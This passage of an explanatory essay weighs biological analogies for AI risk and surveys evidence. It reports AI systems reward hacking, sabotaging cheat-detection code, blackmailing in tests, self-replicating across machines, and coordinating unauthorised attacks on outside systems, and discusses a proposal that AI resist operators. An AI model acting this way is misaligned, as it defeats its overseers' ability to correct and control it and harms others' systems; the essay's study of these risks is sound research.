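Communication gives a better reason for optimism. People don't trade with ants largely because they can't talk to them. If people could explain the job, they could pay ants to inspect narrow pipes. People and AI systems can already talk to each other. In the argument's example, an AI that wants rare orchids hires people to find them instead of building robots. Even if robots became better than people at everything, there might still be some work worth giving to people. But if a robot could find orchids for a dollar a day, a human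 orchid hunter couldn't expect to earn much more, and a person can't live on that in most places.

### Domesticated machines and domesticated people

According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich also compare AI developers with breeders. They think AI may stay tame and useful as long as people direct its evolution.

Müller and colleagues are less confident. In their abstract in The Living Library, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which AI variants compete in the open. Boudry agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be very dangerous but thought they had overstated how close it was. Müller and colleagues replied that breeding can also go wrong, because developers of very complex systems will have to judge them by their behaviour, as a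 breeder judges a dog, and will miss rare failures. If a system fails disastrously once in 100,000 uses, for example, a developer who tries it 10,000 times has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no such failure. At a million uses a day, the system would fail about ten times a day.

They add that a system able to deceive people gains influence over them, which it might use to copy itself with variations and so escape from the breeder. Domestic pigs have often escaped, and several million feral ones now live in the United States. AI might adapt faster than pigs. Bacteria can pick up genes for antibiotic resistance from other species without waiting for the right mutation, and Open Forum notes that an AI system might similarly find and add the code it needs.

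AI might also domesticate people. According to the argument from bees and jellyfish, it might in a sense farm them, keeping them for what they provide now or might provide later, but this need not be a catastrophe. The example given is the Bengal cat, a domestic breed that never has to look for food and doesn't seem worse off for it.

There are more than a billion cattle, while the last aurochs, their wild ancestor, died in Poland in 1627. Domestication helped cattle avoid extinction, but farmers decide what they eat, whether they breed and when they die. Even well-treated pet cats don't control whether they breed. Humans domesticated by AI could likewise be numerous, healthy and even content, and their situation could still be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense.

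### Humans and AI as one organism

A closer partnership between humans and AI might end with the two becoming a single individual. Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) summarises an article in which the biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg explore this possibility. In a major evolutionary transition, units that used to live and reproduce separately become parts of a larger individual, and selection then acts on the whole. Single cells became animals this way, and solitary insects became colonies. Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* describes a union in which people would supply energy and reproduction while AI became the centre for information.

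Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, had already set out what this would require. The way a person and an AI device work together must affect how well they do, and their offspring must inherit that way of working. Human children already resemble their parents, so someone would only have to copy the algorithms from the parents' devices to the child's. For example, a girl's first AI assistant might start as a copy of the one that helped to bring up her mother. Families whose members worked well with their devices would leave more descendants, so the human traits and the algorithms would spread together.

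Very little of this happens now. Companies sell everyone the same few assistants and replace them about once a year, so the combinations of person and assistant hardly differ between families and don't pass from parent to child. Rainey has since worked on how to recognise such a transition, and the Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* stresses that he doesn't predict one. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, asks what would make such a pair think as one individual, since evolving as one doesn't guarantee it.

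The most instructive precedent is the mitochondrion, the part of a cell that releases most of the energy from food. Its ancestor was a free-living bacterium that another microbe took in well over a billion years ago. Every animal, plant and fungus descends from that union. The bacterium's own descendants have thrived, and many human cells contain hundreds of them.

Mitochondria have also lost almost all their independence. Their ancestor probably had thousands of genes, but human mitochondria have 37. Most of the others disappeared or moved to the cell's nucleus, which now holds the instructions for about 99 per cent of the proteins that mitochondria use. The cell also controls how mitochondria multiply and breaks down faulty ones. *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality* notes that units which come to depend completely on others typically lose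 the ability to exist without them.

Even mitochondria can be lost. *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism from the gut of a chinchilla, has none. Its ancestors had them, but picked up bacterial genes that did the one job they still needed mitochondria for, and later generations lost them completely.

People would lose genes much more slowly. *Pan-Evo*, a review of how information evolves, suggests that a mutually beneficial arrangement with AI could slowly make people dependent on it, as selection stopped maintaining brain functions that AI had taken over. It adds that this could take thousands of generations, which for humans means tens of thousands of years. But skills can disappear much sooner, because a generation that never learns a skill can't teach it to the next.

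In remarks on the German science news service idw, Hochberg observes that many of life's great transitions involved a loss of autonomy but led to more complex and stable forms of organisation. That outcome is good for the larger organisation, but people, unlike the bacterium, can object before the transition happens, and those who value making their own decisions could reasonably do so.

Müller and colleagues use the same theory, which Szathmáry helped to create, to warn of a transition in which AI itself starts to evolve as a new form of life. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, one of the institutes behind their work, says this could weaken human control because selection will probably favour AI systems with greater cognitive ability, as measured by benchmark scores, whether or not they remain aligned. Such a transition could leave people outside the new individual.

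### Symbiosis by design

Friederich, who also defends domestication, has proposed that people deliberately build a symbiosis with AI. He objects to aligning AI systems in the narrow sense of making them always try to do what their operators want. Such a system would give its operators enormous power, and a dictator could use it to watch every citizen and defeat every opponent. Even if the first operators were decent, their successors might not be. If the chance of disastrous misuse were 1 per cent each year, it would be about 63 per cent over a century.

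He would prefer AI systems that have some aims of their own, respect human rights and resist anyone who tries to take them over. He compares them to a constitutional court and to universities, whose norms of academic freedom help them resist political pressure. People would freely go along with the systems' preferences because both sides would gain. These systems would be aligned in the broader sense of serving the interests of the people affected, so he objects mainly to obedience.

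An AI system able to resist a dictator could also resist an elected government that wanted to correct a fault it had found in the system. A constitutional court, by contrast, has no army, and legislators can eventually change the constitution. The biological analogy doesn't solve this problem either. Natural mutualisms last because both sides keep gaining from them, whereas mutualism between humans and AI would depend on developers having given the AI the right aims. Friederich has since said that development of such systems may have to slow down radically if it is to turn out well.

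The examples of bees, cattle and mitochondria show that superior power doesn't by itself lead to extermination. In all three cases, the stronger party had a use for the weaker one. People have left plankton alone mainly because they rarely want anything that plankton need. Anyone who predicts human extinction therefore has to explain why AI would stop needing people and why its projects would take the resources people live on.

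## The view that analogies prove little, tested on human evolution and AI training

Writers who fear AI tend to choose analogies about gorillas and owls, while those who do not fear it tend to choose ones about bees and jellyfish. Matthew Barnett thinks this pattern shows what is wrong with arguing by analogy. In 2024 he argued that people should largely stop using analogies to support positions on AI risk and should make detailed claims about AI systems instead.

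Barnett had collected ten examples. Stuart Russell had likened building AI to inviting a superior alien species to be our slaves. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, had used the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and can't make it stop. Barnett accepts that such comparisons can be useful, but he says listeners take them for arguments even when the speaker didn't mean them that way, and come away with a detailed picture that nobody has defended. The word "alien", for example, suggests a creature that shares no history or concepts with us and may be bent on conquest. Language models learn from human writing, so at least the claims about history and concepts are doubtful.

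Barnett also thinks that people choose analogies for the image they evoke. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra once compared training an AI system to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which might grow up to tear someone's face off however charming it is and however well its owners treat it. Barnett asks why she didn't pick a golden retriever, which would have suggested the opposite. He accepts that the chimpanzee shows that a carefully raised creature could turn out dangerous, but not that it shows an AI system is likely to.

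Breeding has made retriever puppies friendly from birth, whereas a baby chimpanzee is born with the dispositions of a wild animal. Which animal is the better comparison therefore depends on whether training shapes an AI system's basic dispositions, as breeding does, or only its outward behaviour, and we can't learn that from either animal.

Barnett grants that analogies can explain a new idea or convey how someone pictures the future, as long as nobody treats them as evidence. They can also supply a base rate, but only if the person making the argument looks for all the relevant cases and not just the ones that support it.

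### Whether anyone can do without analogies

Several people replied that forecasts without explicit analogies rest on hidden ones. Barnett had described the future he expected, in which AI systems are born into human society, fill roles shaped for people and befriend hundreds of millions of them. One critic pointed out that this makes the systems sound like children, which reassures the reader because children seldom grow up to kill everyone. If the passage had begun with inscrutable minds trained on the internet, it would have sounded sinister to say that they were everywhere and befriended everyone. Barnett answered that he had labelled the sketch as a picture and not an argument. That is fair, but he had also called it a straightforward extrapolation of current trends, and an extrapolation also needs a reason to think that future years will be like past ones.

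Another reply was that analogies help people quickly find out where they disagree. If one person compares AI to an alien and another compares it to a sheepdog, they may discover within a minute that they differ over whether learning from human text gives a system human values. Discovering this from two technical accounts could take them much longer.

A third suggestion was to offer analogies in pairs and explain where AI falls between them. Cotra and her interviewer had gone on to discuss a rival comparison, with Google Maps. She objected that programmers wrote Google Maps by deciding what it should do, which is not how developers produce modern AI. Barnett replied that this was a weak rival, because few well-informed optimists think of AI as a kind of map. Pairing therefore works only if an opponent would choose the rival analogy.

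Barnett also complained that comparing AI to pets met more resistance in AI safety circles than comparing it to aliens, although nobody has met an alien. One defence is that people who compare AI to aliens at least admit they don't know what it will be like, while comparing it to a familiar animal makes people overconfident. But this defence fails if listeners already picture aliens as they appear in films.

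These replies show that analogies are hard to avoid and often useful, but not that they are good evidence, so Barnett's main point still stands. The best test of that point is the comparison between human evolution and AI training, the biological analogy that writers have defended and criticised in the most detail.

### Contraception and the aims of AI

Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves, including copies carried by relatives. Biologists call this measure of reproductive success inclusive genetic fitness. Selection produced people who want food, sex, friendship and status, and in the past those desires led fairly reliably to children. People have since invented contraception, and they now often use it to have sex without reproducing.

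Developers train a neural network by gradient descent. They score its output, calculate how a small change in each weight would have affected the score, adjust all the weights slightly to improve it, and repeat this many times. Like natural selection, gradient descent keeps whatever improves the score. A system trained this way might end up with desires that merely accompanied high scores, and might satisfy them in some other way once it could.

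The best-known defenders of this comparison are Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concludes that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained".

The comparison with evolution is only the first step towards that conclusion, and is meant to show that the link between training and the resulting preferences is complicated. The book adds that developers will find some unintended preferences hard to detect or correct, and that others will appear only after an AI has reflected on its aims or built new AIs. Critics who attack only the analogy miss these premises, but the premises need evidence of their own.

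An obvious objection is that plenty of people do want children. Soares and Yudkowsky answer it in *A lot of people want kids*, an online supplement to their book. They point out that sperm banks have to pay donors, whereas a man who really wanted to spread his genes would pay the sperm bank. They also imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other molecular machinery, prevents every illness and leaves the child's personality unchanged. They expect that most parents would eventually accept it, which would mean that parents care about their children and not about their genes. An AI that cared about friendliness the way people care about genetic fitness might invent something that undermines friendliness as contraception undermines fitness.

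The example can also support a more hopeful reading. Parents who chose the treatment would still love their children and look after them, so an AI that cared about people as parents care about children might be quite a good outcome. Soares and Yudkowsky also have to claim that an AI's proxies would drift far from anything people want, and we can't tell from human evolution how far they would drift.

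Some critics object to describing fitness as a goal. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* points out that evolution is not a person and has no goals, but grants that one can restate the argument without goals. The restated argument is that fitness corresponds to the score used in training, and since people don't care about their fitness, AI systems won't care about their score. In the discussion of *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength*, a defender concedes that calling fitness an objective is sloppy shorthand, but still finds natural selection a reasonable analogy. The restated argument is sound as a warning, but as a prediction it generalises from one species to all AI systems.

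### Pope's objection

Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the analogy between human evolution and AI training compares the wrong things. For the analogy to hold, the same people would have had to learn in the ancestral environment and then misbehave in the modern one. But people today grew up in the modern environment, and each person's brain learns from scratch during their own life, through pleasure, pain and surprise. Ancestral and modern humans are therefore separate training runs on different data, so we should expect them to behave differently.

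Pope thinks AI training is more like one person's learning over a lifetime than like human evolution. Training and learning both adjust the network that produces behaviour, whereas evolution adjusts only the genes that help to build it. People also tend to keep valuing what they found rewarding, so someone who grew up loving dogs would be unlikely to abolish them after becoming immensely powerful.

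This comparison also doesn't imply that an AI would follow its training signal perfectly. Most people would refuse to press a button that gave them endless pleasure but killed a relative, even though pressing it would maximise the reward in their brains. In this sense humans are "misaligned" with their own reward, which is usually a good thing.

Pope adds that evolution couldn't make people want genetic fitness because no ancestral human had the concept, whereas AI systems constantly encounter human values in the text they learn from. Pope also argues that developers can penalise bad behaviour when they see it, but evolution couldn't penalise a taste for ice cream before ice cream existed. A summary of *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* also reports this point about penalties.

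The main reply is that a lifetime of learning doesn't start from nothing. Babies like sweet tastes from birth because of genes that selection favoured when sugar was scarce, and this inherited reward system now operates in an environment where soft drinks are common. If the reward system is what evolution trained, then it did go from one environment to another. Much of the dispute is about whether "training" refers to the shaping of the genes or of the brain, and biology doesn't determine which of these should stand for the training of an AI system.

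### The sudden rise of human abilities

The title of Pope's essay refers to Soares's prediction of a "sharp left turn", in which an AI system's abilities suddenly spread to many new fields but its good behaviour does not. Soares draws on the same comparison, citing as his precedent the human species, whose abilities grew enormously in a short time by evolutionary standards.

Pope explains that growth by a peculiarity of evolution. Suppose a brain updates itself twice a second. Over a 20-year generation it makes about 1.2 billion updates, while evolution makes one. In most species nearly all of that learning dies with the animal. Once humans could pass on even one part in 10,000 through culture, knowledge accumulated roughly 100,000 times as fast as evolution could supply it:

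1,200,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 120,000

AI developers don't run a billion steps of learning, delete the result and then make one small change to the design. One method that did put one learning process inside another used 10 to 40 times as much computing on the inner one, and later researchers got about the same performance with almost none of it. No comparable store of wasted learning is waiting for AI to release, so the human jump gives no reason to expect another. (Pope still thinks that AI could improve quickly if AI systems did AI research, but for a different reason.)

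*We don't understand what happened with culture enough* calls this account misleading about evolutionary history. Chimpanzees and many songbirds also pass on some of what they learn, so if culture alone had released the stored-up learning, they should have begun to outpace other species too. If humans instead crossed a cognitive threshold through a modest change in the brain, then a modest change in an AI system might also have large effects.

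Pope concludes that if people understand what caused the human jump, and that cause is absent from AI development, they should not cite evolution in forecasts of AI progress, even as an illustration. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard would eliminate most arguments from past cases, since some known cause usually doesn't carry over exactly. But Pope's rule is close to Bartha's, under which any analogy fails if the two cases are known to differ in a critical feature. The rule is reasonable, though it is doubtful whether anyone understands the human case well enough to apply it.

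### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for clues about AI safety, had made a different objection in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. He breaks the comparison into three claims. The first is that an automatic search finds the algorithm that makes the system intelligent. The second is that the search does most of the design work, so people can't tell how the result works by looking at it. The third is that the finished algorithm is intelligent without the search still running, just as a person can answer a question without further evolution.

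He expects AGI to satisfy at most two of these. Engineers who wanted to fly studied birds and aerodynamics and didn't breed machines for millions of generations. Similarly, he expects people to write the learning algorithm themselves. Learning algorithms are fairly simple but take a lot of computing to run, so it makes sense to design them by hand. Recognising a lorry in a photograph is the reverse, which is why programmers leave that to a learning algorithm. Byrnes therefore gives evolution's role to the engineers:

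| Part of AI development | Counterpart in the evolution comparison | Counterpart in Byrnes's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Program that people write | None | Human genome |
| Training | Natural selection | Learning within a lifetime |
| Trained system | Human brain | How an adult thinks and acts |

Language models only partly fit Byrnes's expectations. People wrote their learning algorithms, as he predicted. But training produced the procedures a model uses to answer questions, and nobody fully understands them. A model can also answer with its weights fixed. Byrnes doubts that a system like GPT-3, an early language model, would be enough for AGI, because people keep learning while they think. It is still an open question whether he is right.

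Byrnes's objection is less reassuring than Pope's. He says that very difficult problems with a system's aims remain on either path and that he doesn't know which path is safer. The ice cream story also still applies in his version. If evolution is the programmer, it wrote a liking for sweetness into the genome to guide people towards ripe fruit, and people then used their intelligence to make ice cream. A human programmer could write a reward with equally unforeseen results.

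### What reviewers said about the book

Barnett returned to the subject in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), written with Erdil and Besiroglu, two co-founders of the AI company Mechanize. They complain that the book's main chapter on misalignment contains a long dialogue between two aliens and several stories about an invented company, but almost no research on real AI systems.

They argue that evolution has only coarse control over motives because the genome holds little information compared with a brain and none of what an animal learns, while gradient descent adjusts every weight in the network directly. They compare gradient descent to upbringing. A child who grows up in a culture that condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too, and in that case, they say, "You do get what you train for." This is another analogy, and a selective one, since many people abandon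 the religion or politics in which their parents raised them.

Developers can also have fine control over a model's weights without having fine control over its motives. Gradient descent responds to how a system performs, and different motives can produce the same performance. An honest shop assistant and one who fears the security camera will both have the right money in the till, so an owner could adjust wages very precisely and still not know which kind of assistant she had hired.

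Soares and Yudkowsky similarly argue that because developers trained chatbots to sound friendly, their friendly tone is little evidence of what they would do with more power. Barnett and colleagues reply that the same could be said of a co-worker who brings home-made biscuits to work. He may be plotting to poison everyone, they argue, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence. They conclude that a theory which fits both good and bad behaviour makes no predictions. This objection has some force, but people trust the co-worker partly because they know a great deal about other people, and they have much less experience of powerful AI systems.

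The book's supporters cite real misbehaviour, including models that blackmailed people in test scenarios, cheated at programming or praised Hitler. Barnett and colleagues answer that this behaviour is recognisably human, and so is evidence against the idea that AI systems have alien drives. They may well be right, but human motives would be little comfort in a system with enormous power, as the history of dictators shows.

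In his review, the philosopher William MacAskill accepts the comparison as an introduction for lay readers but not as a guide to how hard alignment is. He argues that developers, unlike evolution, are trying to produce good behaviour in new situations. They can look inside a system to some extent, train it away from any general wish for power, and test it in many environments, including ones designed to make it fail. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* also argues for a comparison in which someone chooses the result.

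One reply to MacAskill is that some situations can't be tested. Suppose someone wanted to know how a clerk would behave as emperor of the galaxy. Giving him a little more authority at the office wouldn't reveal much, and he wouldn't believe a staged coronation. A capable AI system might likewise recognise that an apparent chance to take over was a test. This is a serious problem for testing, but it doesn't depend on anything about evolution.

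### Experiments on unintended generalisation

Researchers can now test part of the claim directly, by training a model on one thing and looking for changes in its behaviour elsewhere. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues took OpenAI's language model GPT-4o and trained it further on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering requests for code with code that had a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model eight questions about other things, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, as judged by another model. In some, it praised violent dictators or said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the same questions.

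Models trained on secure code didn't change in this way, and neither did models trained on the insecure code when the user in each example had asked for it for a computer security class. The change therefore depended on the apparent intention behind the code.

This experiment avoids Pope's objection about separate training runs, because the same trained model went from one kind of task to another. It also partly supports Barnett and colleagues, since the model behaved like a stock human villain. But the researchers had trained it on bad behaviour, which a careful company would try to avoid.

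Later that year, a team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran an experiment closer to ordinary conditions. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, such as ending a program early so that it appears to pass. Then they trained it on programming tasks from Anthropic's real training that they knew it could cheat on. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it behaved worse on tests for other kinds of misconduct. When the team asked it to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12 per cent of the time.

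Further safety training on conversations made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when it carried out tasks on its own. This supports Soares and Yudkowsky's premise that some problems are hard to detect. The team also cut the wider misconduct by 75 to 90 per cent simply by saying in the training instructions that cheating was acceptable in this setting, though the model went on cheating. The reduction counts against the idea that developers can't correct unintended aims, at least in a model they can still study and retrain.

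Neither experiment shows that a model wants anything in the way a person does. *Book Review*, in the newsletter Changing Lanes, objected that the book never establishes that a capable AI must come to want things. The newsletter has since described a 2026 Anthropic experiment that made the reviewer less sure. Models graded transcripts, and about 74 per cent of their grades were positive when they had learned that a negative grade would lead to punishment for the transcript's author, compared with only 3 per cent when a positive grade would. The models apparently took account of what would happen to someone else. This may be a kind of wanting or an imitation of how kind people grade, and if it is wanting, it is not obviously the dangerous sort.

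### An existence proof without a rate

Human evolution is enough to refute the claim that a process which rewards one thing must produce a mind that wants that thing. This refutation requires only that evolution improves a score, not that it works like gradient descent, and Pope's and Byrnes's objections don't undermine it. It is also less necessary than it used to be, because the experiments on language models show unintended generalisation in AI systems themselves.

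Evolution gives hardly any support to the much stronger claim that AI systems will almost certainly end up with aims fatal to humanity. Human-level intelligence evolved once, so there is no rate to calculate, and all the objections rest on differences between evolution and AI training that could affect how far an AI system's aims would drift. In a rough weighting of the evidence about how training shapes values, Pope once gave about 60 per cent to human learning, 4 per cent to human evolution and the rest to other sources, including experiments on AI. After learning more about how neural networks learn, he moved much of the weight to those experiments.

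That seems the right direction for both sides. Researchers can measure how often unintended aims appear in models of different sizes, how many of them ordinary tests miss, and how often a correction stops working after further training. If all three fell steadily as models became more capable, that would count against Soares and Yudkowsky, while a steady rise would support them.

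## Do AI systems share the causes? Population models and measured behaviour

Measurement can also test whether the causes behind the other comparisons operate in AI systems. The brown tree snake wiped out most of the native birds in Guam's forests because a few snakes grew into a large population without any help. Humans took land that other animals lived on, and hunters working in groups could kill animals much stronger than themselves. Most of the horse population disappeared once people no longer needed horses for work. The corresponding questions about AI are whether systems can spread by themselves, whether they compete with people for resources, whether they cooperate with one another, and how much they still need human labour.

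### Copying in tests

An AI system's equivalent of breeding is self-replication, which means getting a working copy of itself running on another computer without human help. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the component skills separately. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 had a success rate below 5 per cent on 11 such tasks. By the summer of 2025, two models had success rates above 60 per cent.

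Those models were best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and worse at getting a copy to run elsewhere and keeping it running. A system has to complete every stage, so its chance of finishing can be low even when its average success rate is good. With a 60 per cent chance at each of four stages, for example, it would complete all four about 13 per cent of the time. The tasks are also simplified versions of real ones, and AISI judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

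Later tests covered the whole sequence. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* describes how an agent broke into a computer and started a working replica there, which then went on to other computers. One chain of copies passed through four countries. In May 2026 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, reported that the success rate of leading models in these tests had risen from 6 to 81 per cent within a year.

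Some of these replicas ran a different model from the agent that created them. Claude and GPT models can't access their own weights, so Palisade had them install Qwen, an openly available model, instead. A successful Claude agent therefore produced a Qwen agent, and any later generation would have had only Qwen's abilities.

Palisade also built a simulator that chains the measured successes together and assumes an unlimited supply of computers to attack. In the simulation, Claude Opus produced 13,000 replicas in twelve hours, roughly one doubling every 53 minutes. Another twelve hours at that rate would give about 169 million, so a real supply of computers would soon run short. Palisade calls the simulation an upper limit, because the test computers had weak defences and the researchers told the agents which ones to attack.

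In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly compares such test environments to "soft jelly". He expects a far less frightening result on a company network with even a medium level of monitoring. He adds that large models are easy to notice because each new copy means moving about 100 gigabytes of data.

Small models would be easier to miss but are less capable. On 12 October 2026 Anthropic reported tests of whether AI models could spread through poorly secured household devices, such as smart ovens and television boxes. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, models with fewer than 30 billion parameters (weights) could do the separate steps but struggled to complete the whole sequence. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it in simplified tests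 with some of the security removed. Anthropic expected small models to complete the sequence by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate, though it expected them to spread slowly.

The snake breeds without being told to, so the comparison with it depends on whether AI systems replicate spontaneously as well as on whether they can. Palisade instructed its agents to replicate. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* quotes AISI as saying that there is "not yet evidence" of models trying to replicate spontaneously. Müller and colleagues, however, cite experiments in which systems copied themselves without explicit prompting. The two statements may differ mainly over what counts as spontaneous, since a system that copies itself to finish a task has in a sense been prompted, even if nobody expected the task to require copying.

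### Growth and losses

A high success rate doesn't guarantee growth, because a population also loses members. If each copy has an 81 per cent chance of producing one more, but defenders remove 85 per cent of all copies in the same period, the population shrinks.

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, combine population gains and losses in one equation. They first define what they are counting, which most biological comparisons with AI leave vague. A unit is an active AI system that can help add more units. Copied weights don't count until a system is running on them, and a controlling agent and its subagents count as one unit if they act as one system. New units need not be copies, because the population can also recruit systems that are already running.

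Suppose first that the units work alone. Let N be the number of units, q the chance that one unit's attempt to add others succeeds, κ the average number added per success, and μ the share of units lost during the time an attempt takes. The expected change over that interval is:

N(κq − μ)

The population grows if κq is greater than μ and shrinks if κq is less than μ. N multiplies gains and losses equally, so the size of the population doesn't affect whether it grows or shrinks.

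Cooperation changes this. Crawley and Tanaka next suppose that all N units work on one joint attempt, which succeeds with probability p(N), and that a success allows every unit to add κ others. The change per interval becomes:

N[κp(N) − μ]

Now the balance can depend on N, because a larger group may be more likely to succeed.

Ecologists call this pattern the Allee effect, after Warder Clyde Allee, who found with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish in water containing silver particles survived longer in groups than alone. The effect is weak if small populations still grow, but more slowly than larger ones, and strong if they shrink. Small new colonies of the spongy moth, an invasive forest pest in North America, often die out without treatment because too few adults find mates.

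### How the threshold arises

Crawley and Tanaka derive a formula for p(N) by modelling the task as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. Searching one level deeper multiplies the work but solves only a fixed fraction of the cases still unsolved. If every branch splits into ten, a group needs ten times as many units to search one more level. The chance of failure therefore falls slowly as the group grows, by the same proportion each time the group doubles.

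For illustration, take κ = 1, μ = 0.2 and:

p(N) = 1 − 0.9(N/10)^(−0.1)

Ten units then fail 90 per cent of the time. Each doubling cuts the failure rate by about 7 per cent of its value, so 20 units fail 84 per cent of the time and 40 units 78 per cent. The population grows once it passes about 32 units, because the chance of success then exceeds 20 per cent, the share of units lost in each interval. The table compares these groups with units that work alone and each succeed 10 per cent of the time.

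| Units | Change per interval, working alone | Chance that a joint attempt succeeds | Change per interval, working together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −10% | 10% | −10% |
| 32 | −10% | 20% | About 0 |
| 100 | −10% | 28.5% | +8.5% |
| 1,000 | −10% | 43% | +23% |

A group of 100 units doubles in about seven intervals and grows faster as it gets larger, even though no unit becomes more capable. The threshold is about 32 units. It falls to about 18 if ten units succeed 15 per cent of the time instead of 10 per cent, and rises to about 123 if defenders remove 30 per cent of units per interval instead of 20 per cent.

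Small trials can therefore be misleading. In one of Crawley and Tanaka's examples, a laboratory tests 16 agents and correctly finds that a population of that size would decline, but a population of more than about 463 of the same agents would grow. They recommend that developers gradually increase the number of agents in controlled environments, measure how success changes with group size, and repeat the tests for each new generation of models.

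### What the model assumes

Crawley and Tanaka call this a toy theory. It shows that a threshold follows from certain assumptions, but they say it isn't meant to make precise predictions about real AI populations, and they leave open whether any existing population is near a threshold.

One assumption is that the share lost stays the same as the population grows. But defenders may notice a large group more easily than a small one. If they removed 30 per cent of a group of 100 in the illustration, the group would shrink by about 1.5 per cent per interval instead of growing.

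The model also assumes that nothing runs short. Each success lets every unit add κ more, even when there are very many units, so a group of 1,000 gains ten times as many units from one success as a group of 100. Crawley and Tanaka say this would fit a barrier that lets all the units through once any of them has opened it. It would not fit a success that yields a fixed amount of computing power. If each success made room for only ten new units, the group of 100 would gain about three per interval on average and lose 20. The model's results depend heavily on this assumption, which holds for long in few natural populations. The snakes on Guam, for example, eventually ran short of birds.

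The model also assumes that ten times as many units do ten times as much useful work. Crawley and Tanaka try other assumptions, again for the laboratory that tests 16 agents. If extra units duplicate some of each other's work, the threshold rises from about 463 to 1,714 units. If communication becomes a bottleneck, the benefit of extra units levels off, and no population can grow when cooperation helps only slightly. If crowding reduces the work done, growth is possible only between about 761 and 2,610 units.

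The most important number is how quickly success at adding units rises with group size, and nobody has measured it. As a rough check, Crawley and Tanaka fitted their formula to OpenAI's published results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model, working in groups of 1, 4 and 16. On a test of computer security skills, the exponent (0.1 in the illustration above) was between 0.025 and 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the model did. The threshold for the laboratory in their example would be about 1,800 units with the lower exponent and about 90 with the higher one. Three group sizes are too few to choose between these, and the test didn't involve adding units.

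*The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) uses population and ecosystem models to derive three indicators for assessing AI risk, to illustrate how such models could inform AI policy. Like Crawley and Tanaka's threshold, these indicators would need testing against measurements of real AI systems. Even a sound indicator could give many false alarms, as with the early-warning signals for lakes.

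### Coordination among real agents

The evidence that AI agents cooperate is better than the evidence that they spread. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Crawley and Tanaka's summary of the investigations, the agents set up a message board inside OpenAI's own systems, used it to share their discoveries, and coordinated unauthorised attacks on other organisations' systems. They did this to obtain rewards, and needed neither loyalty to one another nor a wish to spread.

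That is strong evidence that agents can organise themselves for a purpose their developer didn't intend. It also fits part of the population model, because Crawley and Tanaka count recruiting agents that are already running as one way a population can grow, and give this incident as an example. But recruitment only moves agents from one activity to another, so it has to stop once every available agent has joined. In this case, OpenAI was also supplying the computers and could turn them off.

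The incident doesn't show how much the number of agents helped either, since nobody ran the same attack with far fewer. Crawley and Tanaka cite controlled studies that give some idea. In one, teams of agents exploited software weaknesses better than a single agent did. In another, success at reproducing software kept rising with group size, up to 1,024 agents. Crawley and Tanaka also cite evidence that the effort of coordinating can cancel out the benefit of more agents on some tasks.

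OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, but its published tests of groups of agents on security tasks go no higher than 16 agents. Mathematics may be much easier or much harder to divide up than an attack on a defended network, so results from one don't necessarily apply to the other.

Cooperation among AI systems probably needs less explanation than cooperation among animals. Animal cooperation had to evolve, through kin selection for example, whereas developers increasingly train agents to divide up and delegate work, so agents have some ability to cooperate from the start. We don't yet know when they will use it against people's wishes, and comparing them to wolves or hunters can't settle that.

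### Competition for a scarce resource

Agents that can cooperate may still get in each other's way. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, tested this with seven small language models that repeatedly chose whether to try to use a shared resource, like electric cars sharing a few charging points. The resource could serve between one and six agents at a time. Each agent knew how many had tried to use it in recent rounds, but not its capacity or how many other agents there were.

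If too many agents tried, the system overloaded, and those that had held back scored a point while the others lost one. If there was room for every agent that tried, those agents scored the point. Johnson compared populations of increasing sophistication. In the simplest, the agents were identical and did not learn. In others, the agents had different models, learned from their results, or also formed groups with agents that behaved similarly.

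The most sophisticated populations hardly ever overloaded the resource when it could serve well over half the agents, but the simplest population did best when it could serve fewer than half. When the resource could serve only one agent, the population with every addition overloaded it in 91.5 per cent of rounds. Seven agents that each tried to use it with a probability of one in seven would overload it in about 26 per cent.

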